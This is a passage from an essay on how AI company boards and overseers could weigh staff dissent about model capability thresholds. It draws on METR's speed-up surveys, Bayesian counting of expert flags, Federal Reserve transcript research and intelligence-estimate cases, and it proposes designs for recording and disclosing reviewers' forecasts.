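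METR had some reason to think that even the answers about value were too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group. The 2025 trial may have taught them appropriate caution, it may have made them too cautious, or AI may help less with the work they do. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If that is right, showing people how wrong their colleagues have been improves their answers, which is a good reason to record how accurate estimates turn out to be.

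Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample was far from random. But the results fit what is known about Anthropic. The Decoder reports that in March 2026 the median estimate among 130 Anthropic employees was that Claude Mythos Preview had raised their output fourfold. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys imagine doing all their present tasks without AI, including many they would never have bothered with before they had it.

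### Forecasts that have met their outcomes

Technical people sometimes underestimate what AI can do, as recent forecasts show. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra published predictions for the year. Within about two months, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the ones about software engineering already felt "much too conservative". According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt's forecast was also well below what METR found. These forecasters are close observers rather than AI company staff, but their errors show that a board could not rely on lowering every technical estimate by a fixed proportion. Cutting every estimate by a third would have made them more accurate in early 2025 but less accurate a year later.

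AI companies' public forecasts are mostly too vague to score. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Critics said that September that he had been wrong about the software industry, and he has since said that the prediction came true inside Anthropic. By mid-2026, according to The Decoder, Anthropic's leaders said AI was writing more than 90% of the company's code, counting scripts and experiments. Whether Amodei was right depends on whose code he meant and what counts as code.

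Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" also cannot be properly scored, because the company did not give a probability. It told the US government in March 2025 that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. A post on Redwood Research's blog put the chance of this at about 6% and asked Anthropic for more precise predictions about intermediate steps. The forecast period has not ended, so neither side has been proved right, but the 6% estimate can be scored when it does.

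### Five experts out of sixteen

Suppose a company's board initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. It then asks 16 experts, and five say the model has crossed it. Anthropic's February survey had the same split at first, but the rates below are invented and are not estimates of how the surveyed employees perform.

Assume that each expert flags 60% of real crossings and also raises a false alarm in 15% of cases where the model falls short. Assume too that the experts reach their answers independently. The board can then work out the new chance in four steps:

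1. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111.
2. A flag is 60/15 = 4 times as likely if the model has crossed the threshold as if it has not. Five flags therefore multiply the odds by 4^5 = 1,024.
3. An expert who does not flag is evidence the other way. The ratio is 40/85, or about 0.47, and for 11 experts it is 0.47^11, or about 0.00025.
4. Multiplying these gives 0.111 × 1,024 × 0.00025, or odds of about 0.028. That is a chance of about 3%.

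So five warnings have made the board less worried. Now suppose the experts are more reluctant to speak up, and each flags only 40% of real crossings but raises a false alarm just 5% of the time. Each flag then multiplies the odds of a crossing by 8, and five flags multiply them by 32,768. Each of the 11 answers without a flag multiplies the odds by 60/95, or about 0.63, and all 11 multiply them by about 0.0064. The odds rise to about 23 to 1, a chance of about 96%.

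Five flags suggest different conclusions in the two groups because the board should expect a different number from each. In the first group, about ten of the 16 experts would have flagged the model if it had crossed the threshold, and two or three would have flagged it by mistake if it had not. Five is closer to the number of mistaken flags expected. In the second group, the board should expect about six flags if the model has crossed the threshold and about one if it has not, so five looks like a real crossing.

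| Flags real crossings | Raises false alarms | Flags expected if crossed | Flags expected if not | Chance after five flags | Chance if the 16 are worth four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15% | 9.6 | 2.4 | 3% | 7% |
| 40% | 5% | 6.4 | 0.8 | 96% | 30% |

A director who knew only that five of 16 experts disagreed could not tell whether the chance that the five were right was 3% or 96%. Describing them as "only five" or "as many as five" would be a guess about rates that nobody had measured.

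### When the experts share sources and talk to each other

Both answers are also far too confident, because real colleagues don't form their judgments independently. In the first group, two more flags would have raised the chance from 3% to 67%, which makes sense only if each flag is a new piece of evidence. If five researchers are all worried by the same coding test, they share one piece of evidence, and if the test is faulty, all five are wrong. The other 11 may likewise have relied on one reassuring chart.

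The last column of the table shows a rough correction, which counts the 16 experts as only four independent ones by taking the fourth root of the number that multiplies the starting odds. The 3% rises to 7% and the 96% falls to 30%. Both are closer to the board's starting 10% because the experts have given it less information than 16 independent experts would. The choice of four is arbitrary, and the right number would be one if all 16 had copied the same colleague.

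In the mid-1950s, US intelligence agencies all accepted an Air Force projection of 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus about 50 converted into tankers. The agencies' agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed because most of them were repeating the Air Force's figures. The CIA corrected the error only after it studied Soviet aircraft factories itself, using photographs from U-2 flights.

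Discussion can improve experts' judgement, but it makes the count harder to interpret. If one expert explains a flaw in a test that the other 15 had missed, they may all rightly change their minds. But they may also defer to whoever is most senior or most certain. The final count would be the same, and the company can't tell the two cases apart unless it has kept the answers people gave before the discussion.

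### How a company could build a record

A company could measure rates like those in the example. Systems cross major thresholds too rarely to provide enough data, so the company would use the same kind of small, checkable forecasts as a trial of rival teams. Staff would give a probability, a reason and the evidence they relied on, so that the company could see which of them were using the same source.

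Everyone who saw the evidence should answer, including those who agree with the official judgement. If only dissenters kept a record, nobody could tell whether they did better than their colleagues. The company should note who declined to answer, since METR's second trial went wrong largely because of who did not take part. Someone with no stake in the result should judge each outcome against wording fixed in advance.

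METR hopes to survey the same workers again and compare the gains they forecast with the gains they later report. This would reveal any differences between the two, but it would have missed the error made by programmers in the 2025 trial, whose forecasts and later reports nearly matched and were both wrong. At least some questions therefore need an outside measurement, such as a timed comparison. METR suggests short, intensive trials with better pay, so that fewer people drop out.

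A useful record would take time to build. After 20 cases in which a model fell short, an expert with a 15% false-alarm rate will have raised about three false alarms and one with a 5% rate about one, so luck could easily reverse their order. After 100 cases the averages are 15 and five, and the difference is much clearer. The company should also give more weight to recent questions, because the errors of 2025 and 2026 were in opposite directions.

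The board could then receive a sentence such as "Five of 16 people flagged the threshold, three of them because of the same test, and people who flagged similar questions over the past year were right 40% of the time." The board would still need to read their reasons, because a good record on coding questions may not carry over to biology.

A company with no record of how often its dissenters have been right can start by making both sides justify their claims in detail. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet armed forces had 3,624,000 members, about 700,000 fewer than the US estimate at the time. Some people at the CIA suspected that he was telling the truth. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, ordered a new estimate, and the agency pressed the military services to justify their numbers in detail, which in many cases they could not do. By May all the services had accepted that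 Khrushchev's figure was "substantially correct".

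## Whether staff speak less frankly when outsiders will read them

A record of staff forecasts is useful only if people enter what they think. Managers may object that nobody will be candid if directors, regulators or journalists will read the entries. If they are right, a company that publishes its staff's disagreements could tell its overseers less than before.

### The argument and its rival

The argument has four steps:

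1. Staff expect outsiders to read what they say.
2. They fear blame, either for being wrong or for embarrassing the company.
3. They therefore hedge, agree with whoever is in charge, or keep quiet.
4. The group loses information, and its judgement gets worse.

The second step is easy to believe after OpenAI's disputed firing of three safety researchers, especially because whistleblower laws offer little protection to anyone who talks to an evaluator.

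The other steps are less certain. Staff who already assume that anything in writing could leak may not change what they write. Some may exaggerate a disagreement to look independent. Economists' models predict that people who are confident in their own expertise will do this, and that people who are not will conform. Even when staff do hold back, the judgement suffers only if they had something useful to say.

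The rival argument is that exposure makes people prepare better. A researcher who knows a regulator will read her estimate may check the data first. Economists call this the discipline effect. It can occur alongside conformity, so the practical question is which effect is larger.

### The transcripts of 1993

The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. From the 1970s, staff taped its meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. Staff did reuse the tapes, but only after typing up nearly every word and filing the transcripts. Most members learned this in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later did the same for new ones.

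Researchers can compare what the same Federal Reserve officials said before and after they knew that outsiders would read their discussions. Alan Greenspan, then the chair, had warned Congress that publishing the discussions would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) tested his prediction on meetings from 1989 to 1997. At each one, Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the others gave their views, and those with a vote then voted. After 1993, members were less likely to voice disagreement with the proposal, even after accounting for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts. Their votes, which had always been public, did not change. Meade and Stasavage treat this as a check, because whatever made members quieter in discussion did not affect what outsiders could already see.

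Open disagreement was not very common in those years. *The FOMC* (Meade, 2005), as corrected, reports that 11.8% of voters and 19.3% of non-voters spoke against Greenspan's proposed rate. The figures first published were 28% and 34%. Only 7.5% of official votes were dissents, so some members argued against a proposal and then voted for it.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to measure what members talked about and how. In the policy debate after 1993, members on average spoke 30% more words but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. These averages could mislead because the economy was changing and the Fed also began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed short interruptions. The researchers therefore compared newcomers with veterans, reasoning that people without an established reputation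 have more at stake when outsiders read what they said.

The table gives the change for a newcomer relative to a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before the change.

| What members did | Discussion of the economy | Debate on policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | Up 48% | Up 78% |
| Statements made | No clear change | Down 34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | Down 52% |
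| Range of topics | Wider | Narrower |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | Not measured | Up 3.5% |

In the discussion of the economy, which members spend weeks preparing for, the newcomers brought more data and raised subjects that their colleagues had not. In the policy debate, where they had to respond to Greenspan on the spot, they asked fewer questions and kept to a narrower range of subjects. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the comparison as if the change had happened in October 1990, they found almost no such pattern.

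The result on dissent is weaker than the others. It relies on an estimate of how closely each speech resembled those of known dissenters. When the researchers instead used Meade and Stasavage's direct coding of who had disagreed, the difference between newcomers and veterans was not statistically significant.

Private conversations don't seem to explain the findings. Greenspan used to visit governors one by one in the week before a meeting, so some of the real argument could have moved to those visits. But the main results grew stronger when the researchers left the governors out of the analysis.

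To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues checked whether others later discussed the topics a member had raised. After 1993 newcomers had more of this influence, including on Greenspan, and the researchers conclude that discipline was probably at least as strong as conformity. They do not claim that interest-rate decisions improved, and a topic can spread through a committee without improving its members' judgement.

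*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) tries to estimate the quality of the advice itself, using 5,570 recommendations from 1970 to 2008. It also finds less disagreement after 1993, with a fall among governors of about ten percentage points, from 29%. Yet its model implies that members recommended the right policy more often overall when they expected the public to read their recommendations, because they suppressed personal leanings to look competent and unbiased. This improvement came in recessions, whereas in booms members were right more often under secrecy. These results are much less solid than the finding about disagreement, because the model has to infer which policy was right, partly from the recommendations themselves.

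These results are less reassuring for an overseer than for the Fed, because a committee may decide as well as before, or better, and still leave a record with fewer doubts for the overseer to find. But Hays, in *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*, quotes Meade herself as unsure that longer, prepared remarks mean that members had stopped debating.

### Unnamed dots and named votes

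The Fed shows disagreement among its members partly through a chart of their interest rate forecasts. It has published the chart four times a year since 2012, with each member's forecast as an unnamed dot. *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review* (Saphir, 2026) reports that in June 2026 nine members expected higher rates by the end of the year, eight expected no change and one expected a cut. A single official forecast would have hidden that members were evenly divided over whether rates would rise.

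A dot doesn't show the reasoning behind it. Readers can't match it to the same person's forecasts for inflation and jobs, so they can't tell whether two members disagree about the economy or about what to do. The anonymity is also imperfect. June had only 18 dots because the new chair, Kevin Warsh, declined to submit one and said so. And if a member had recently argued for lower rates in a speech, readers would have suspected that member of submitting the only forecast of a cut.

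The Fed names the members who dissent, and its statement includes a sentence on why each one disagreed. On October 28, 2026, the committee voted 10 to 2 to leave rates unchanged. The two dissenters, Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, wanted a quarter-point increase (Sahm 2026, *Interrogating confusion at the Fed*). Readers can look up what Cook and Hammack have said before and how accurate it turned out to be.

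Members seldom use this option. Warsh, quoted by the blog Conversable Economist (2016), observed that neither Greenspan nor his successor, Ben Bernanke, had ever voted in the minority, whereas colleagues had outvoted the governor of the Bank of England nine times since 1997. The University of Texas's *How the Fed makes decisions* (2025) calls this "disagreement without dissent". Members differ persistently, often about how many jobs would be lost in bringing inflation down, but the committee usually appears united.

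The Fed may stop publishing the dots. Warsh thinks such forecasts tie policymakers to a path, and he has set up a task force to review them. Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed’s forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, thinks Warsh is probably right that they are more trouble than they are worth. If investors treat a forecast as a promise, that is a real problem, and an AI company with shareholders could face it too. But missed forecasts are a poor reason to stop publishing, because readers need to see the misses to learn how far to trust the forecasters.

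### Anonymity in a team of 16

An AI company could copy the Federal Reserve's dot plot by publishing each reviewer's probability without a name. Keeping reviewers anonymous is harder in a small team. The organisers of Anthropic's survey knew whom to send follow-up messages to, so an outside body would have to collect the answers and pass on only their spread.

Colleagues could still guess who dissented. If one of 16 people dissents and nobody knows anything else, a guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right. If the dissenter mentions a test that only four people ran, the chance is 1 in 4. If the other three have defended the official judgement in meetings, colleagues can work out who the dissenter is.

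An average can also reveal one person's answer. Suppose a company reports that 16 people put the chance of a crossed threshold at 12% on average. One of them leaves, and the remaining 15 average 8% in the next survey. If nobody else changed their mind, the person who left had said 72%, because 16 × 12 − 15 × 8 = 72.

Survey researchers have a method for sensitive questions that protects people even from whoever collects the answers. Each person tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and those who get tails toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Any "yes" might have come from the coin. With 16 people, the second toss should produce about four of the yeses, so the company subtracts four from the total and doubles what remains. The estimate will typically be wrong by three or four people, too large an error to be useful if the true number is five. With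 400 people, the typical error is about 17 people, or four percentage points, so the method suits a whole workforce much better than a review team.

For a team of 16, the collector should publish the figures in broad ranges, avoid publishing averages repeatedly, and rewrite each reason without details that point to one person. Whoever wrote the reason should check the new wording before anyone else reads it. Some reasons will be less persuasive without those details, and these are better sent to a reader who can keep them confidential.

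### Iran in 2007 and Venezuela in 2025

On October 24, 2007, Mike McConnell, the US Director of National Intelligence, ordered that the key judgements of National Intelligence Estimates should not normally be declassified. *DNI Discourages Declassification of Intel Estimates* (Aftergood, 2007) quotes his reason, a "real and a perceived danger that analysts will adopt less bold approaches" if they expect publication. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who advised the CIA on declassification, agreed. He thought it was hard for an author not to wonder how a sentence would read in the New York Times. Michael Tanji, who had contributed to several estimates, replied that "public opinion does not enter into the calculus". Jervis and Tanji offered only their own experience, and McConnell cited no study in his order.

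Less than six weeks later the government published the key judgements on Iran's nuclear programme. McConnell had kept the power to make exceptions, and officials said that the agencies' view had changed so much that the public needed an accurate account. The agencies had written the text expecting it to stay secret. It opened with the finding that Iran had halted its weapons programme, and a footnote explained that the halt did not include Iran's declared uranium enrichment. Officials who followed Iran knew how much enrichment mattered, but many other readers concluded that the danger had passed. McConnell told the Senate in February 2008 that, given more time, he would have described the programme differently.

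Writing for outsiders does not always mean hedging. The authors were frank, and the public still misunderstood them. If they had expected to be published, they might have put the point about enrichment in the first sentence, which would have made the text clearer and no less bold.

The 2025 case is better evidence that candour can have bad consequences. In March of that year President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act to deport alleged members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua, saying that Nicolás Maduro's government was directing the gang. In a memorandum dated April 7, the National Intelligence Council judged that Maduro's government was probably not directing the gang's operations in the United States. The memorandum recorded that FBI analysts agreed with most of this but thought that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members travel to the United States and used them as proxies.

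The government released a redacted version of the text in early May after the Freedom of the Press Foundation requested it. Readers could see both the judgement and the dissent, which was somewhat closer to the President's position. About a week later Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, removed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. Critics said she had punished them for an inconvenient finding.

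Emails obtained by the New York Times show that Gabbard's chief of staff asked for the draft memorandum to be rewritten so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or the President. The main conclusion stayed the same. The request supports Jervis's claim that the prospect of publicity increases political pressure. But the pressure came from superiors who would have read the memorandum anyway, so keeping it from the public would not have fully protected the people who wrote it. Those who lost their posts had led the work on the official judgement, while the dissent came from another agency. Staff at an AI company may likewise run less risk by disagreeing with their colleagues than by contradicting something the chief executive has said in public.

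### Shares, lawsuits and investors

Many AI company staff hold shares in their employer, which gives them a financial reason for caution that intelligence analysts and central bankers mostly lack. If a published dissent lowered the share price by 2%, a researcher with $2 million in shares would lose $40,000, and so would every colleague with a similar holding. Owning shares can also encourage staff to voice dissent that suggests faster progress, since investors may welcome it.

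Fear of lawsuits also discourages people from writing down their doubts at all. After an accident, a plaintiff's lawyer could use a record showing that two reviewers had warned against the release. A promise not to publish such warnings does little to help, because a court can order a company to hand over unpublished internal documents. Ilya Sutskever, for example, had to testify about a memo he had sent OpenAI's directors as a disappearing email. Companies can sometimes protect a review by running it through their lawyers, but then outside overseers may not see it either.

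Companies that sell securities must also avoid misleading investors. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court gave the example of a company that tells investors it believes a practice is legal. The company need not mention that one junior lawyer doubts this if six senior colleagues approve the practice, even if the junior lawyer later proves right. But it may mislead investors if it states an opinion against its lawyers' advice and doesn't say so. By analogy, an AI company could probably omit a lone dissent about a model but would take a bigger risk by omitting the view of half its reviewers. That gives managers a reason to want few staff to dissent, although lawyers have reason to want any serious dissent disclosed.

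### Delay, anonymity and confidential readers

The best design depends on who needs the information and how soon.

| Design | What overseers get | Likely cost to frankness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish names and reasons at once | Everything, in time to act | High, especially for junior staff | People may stop raising half-formed doubts |
| Publish names and reasons after a delay | Everything, but late | Lower | The model may be obsolete by then |
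| Publish unnamed figures at once | The spread of opinion | Low in large groups | No reasons, and weak protection in small teams |
| Give names and reasons to a confidential reader | Everything, in time to act | Low if staff trust the reader | The public has to trust the reader too |

Delaying publication looks less useful for AI companies than for central banks. The Fed's members changed their behaviour even though the transcripts were published only after five years, and a dispute about an AI model would be of little practical use by then. A six-month delay would keep the information more current but protect staff less.

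Reports lose the least information when they go to a confidential reader who can question the author and has no say over her career. That reader could be a board committee, a regulator or an embedded assessor. Anthropic's August risk report is somewhat encouraging, because the private version was franker than the public one about the speed-up in research. But this is a single case, and the company wrote both versions, so it doesn't show what individual employees would tell such a reader.

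The Bank of England's rate-setters debate freely on the first day of a meeting and explain their positions from prepared texts on the second. On Warsh's advice, the Bank sensibly publishes transcripts of the second day only, after eight years. Hansen and colleagues endorse this arrangement because the discipline that comes with publication improves prepared statements, which have little spontaneity to lose.

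An AI company could combine these ideas by having reviewers argue in a meeting that nobody records. Each reviewer would then give the confidential reader a probability and a reason, under her own name. The company would publish the spread of probabilities without names in the risk report, and any reviewer could choose to publish a signed dissent. The reasons could still leak, as details of Team B's work did in 1976.

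### A test inside a company

A company could test whether staff are less frank when outsiders will read their answers by randomly varying the audience. For example, it could ask 200 employees to each answer 12 forecasting questions whose outcomes will be clear within six months. A computer would randomly assign each answer one of four audiences: only the researchers running the study, a confidential outside reader, the public without the employee's name, or the public with the name. The company would tell employees the audience before they answered, and then share each answer only as it had said it would.

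The study should include some questions on which the company's leaders have already taken a position, such as whether the next model will pass a test that they expect it to fail. Staff have little to fear from disagreeing about a trivial benchmark, so asking only trivial questions would make it seem that outside readers don't make staff less frank.

If the prospect of outside readers mainly makes staff less frank, their named answers will be closer to the leaders' position than their private answers to the same question, and less accurate. If it mainly makes them more careful, their named answers will cite more evidence and be more accurate. The researchers should report results for junior and senior staff separately, because the two groups could respond in opposite ways and an average could hide this.

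The design would produce 600 answers for each audience. If the squared-error scores of people answering the same question typically vary by about 0.25, the study would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.04 between two audiences. Employees might discuss their answers with each other, which would obscure differences between audiences, so a larger study could assign each team to a single audience instead.

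The choice between named and unnamed answers should depend on how much the answers vary as well as how accurate they are. Named answers might be more accurate but also more alike, which would resemble what happened at the Fed. In that case, the company could first collect private figures to learn how far its staff disagree, then ask for signed reasons a week later, once people had checked their facts.
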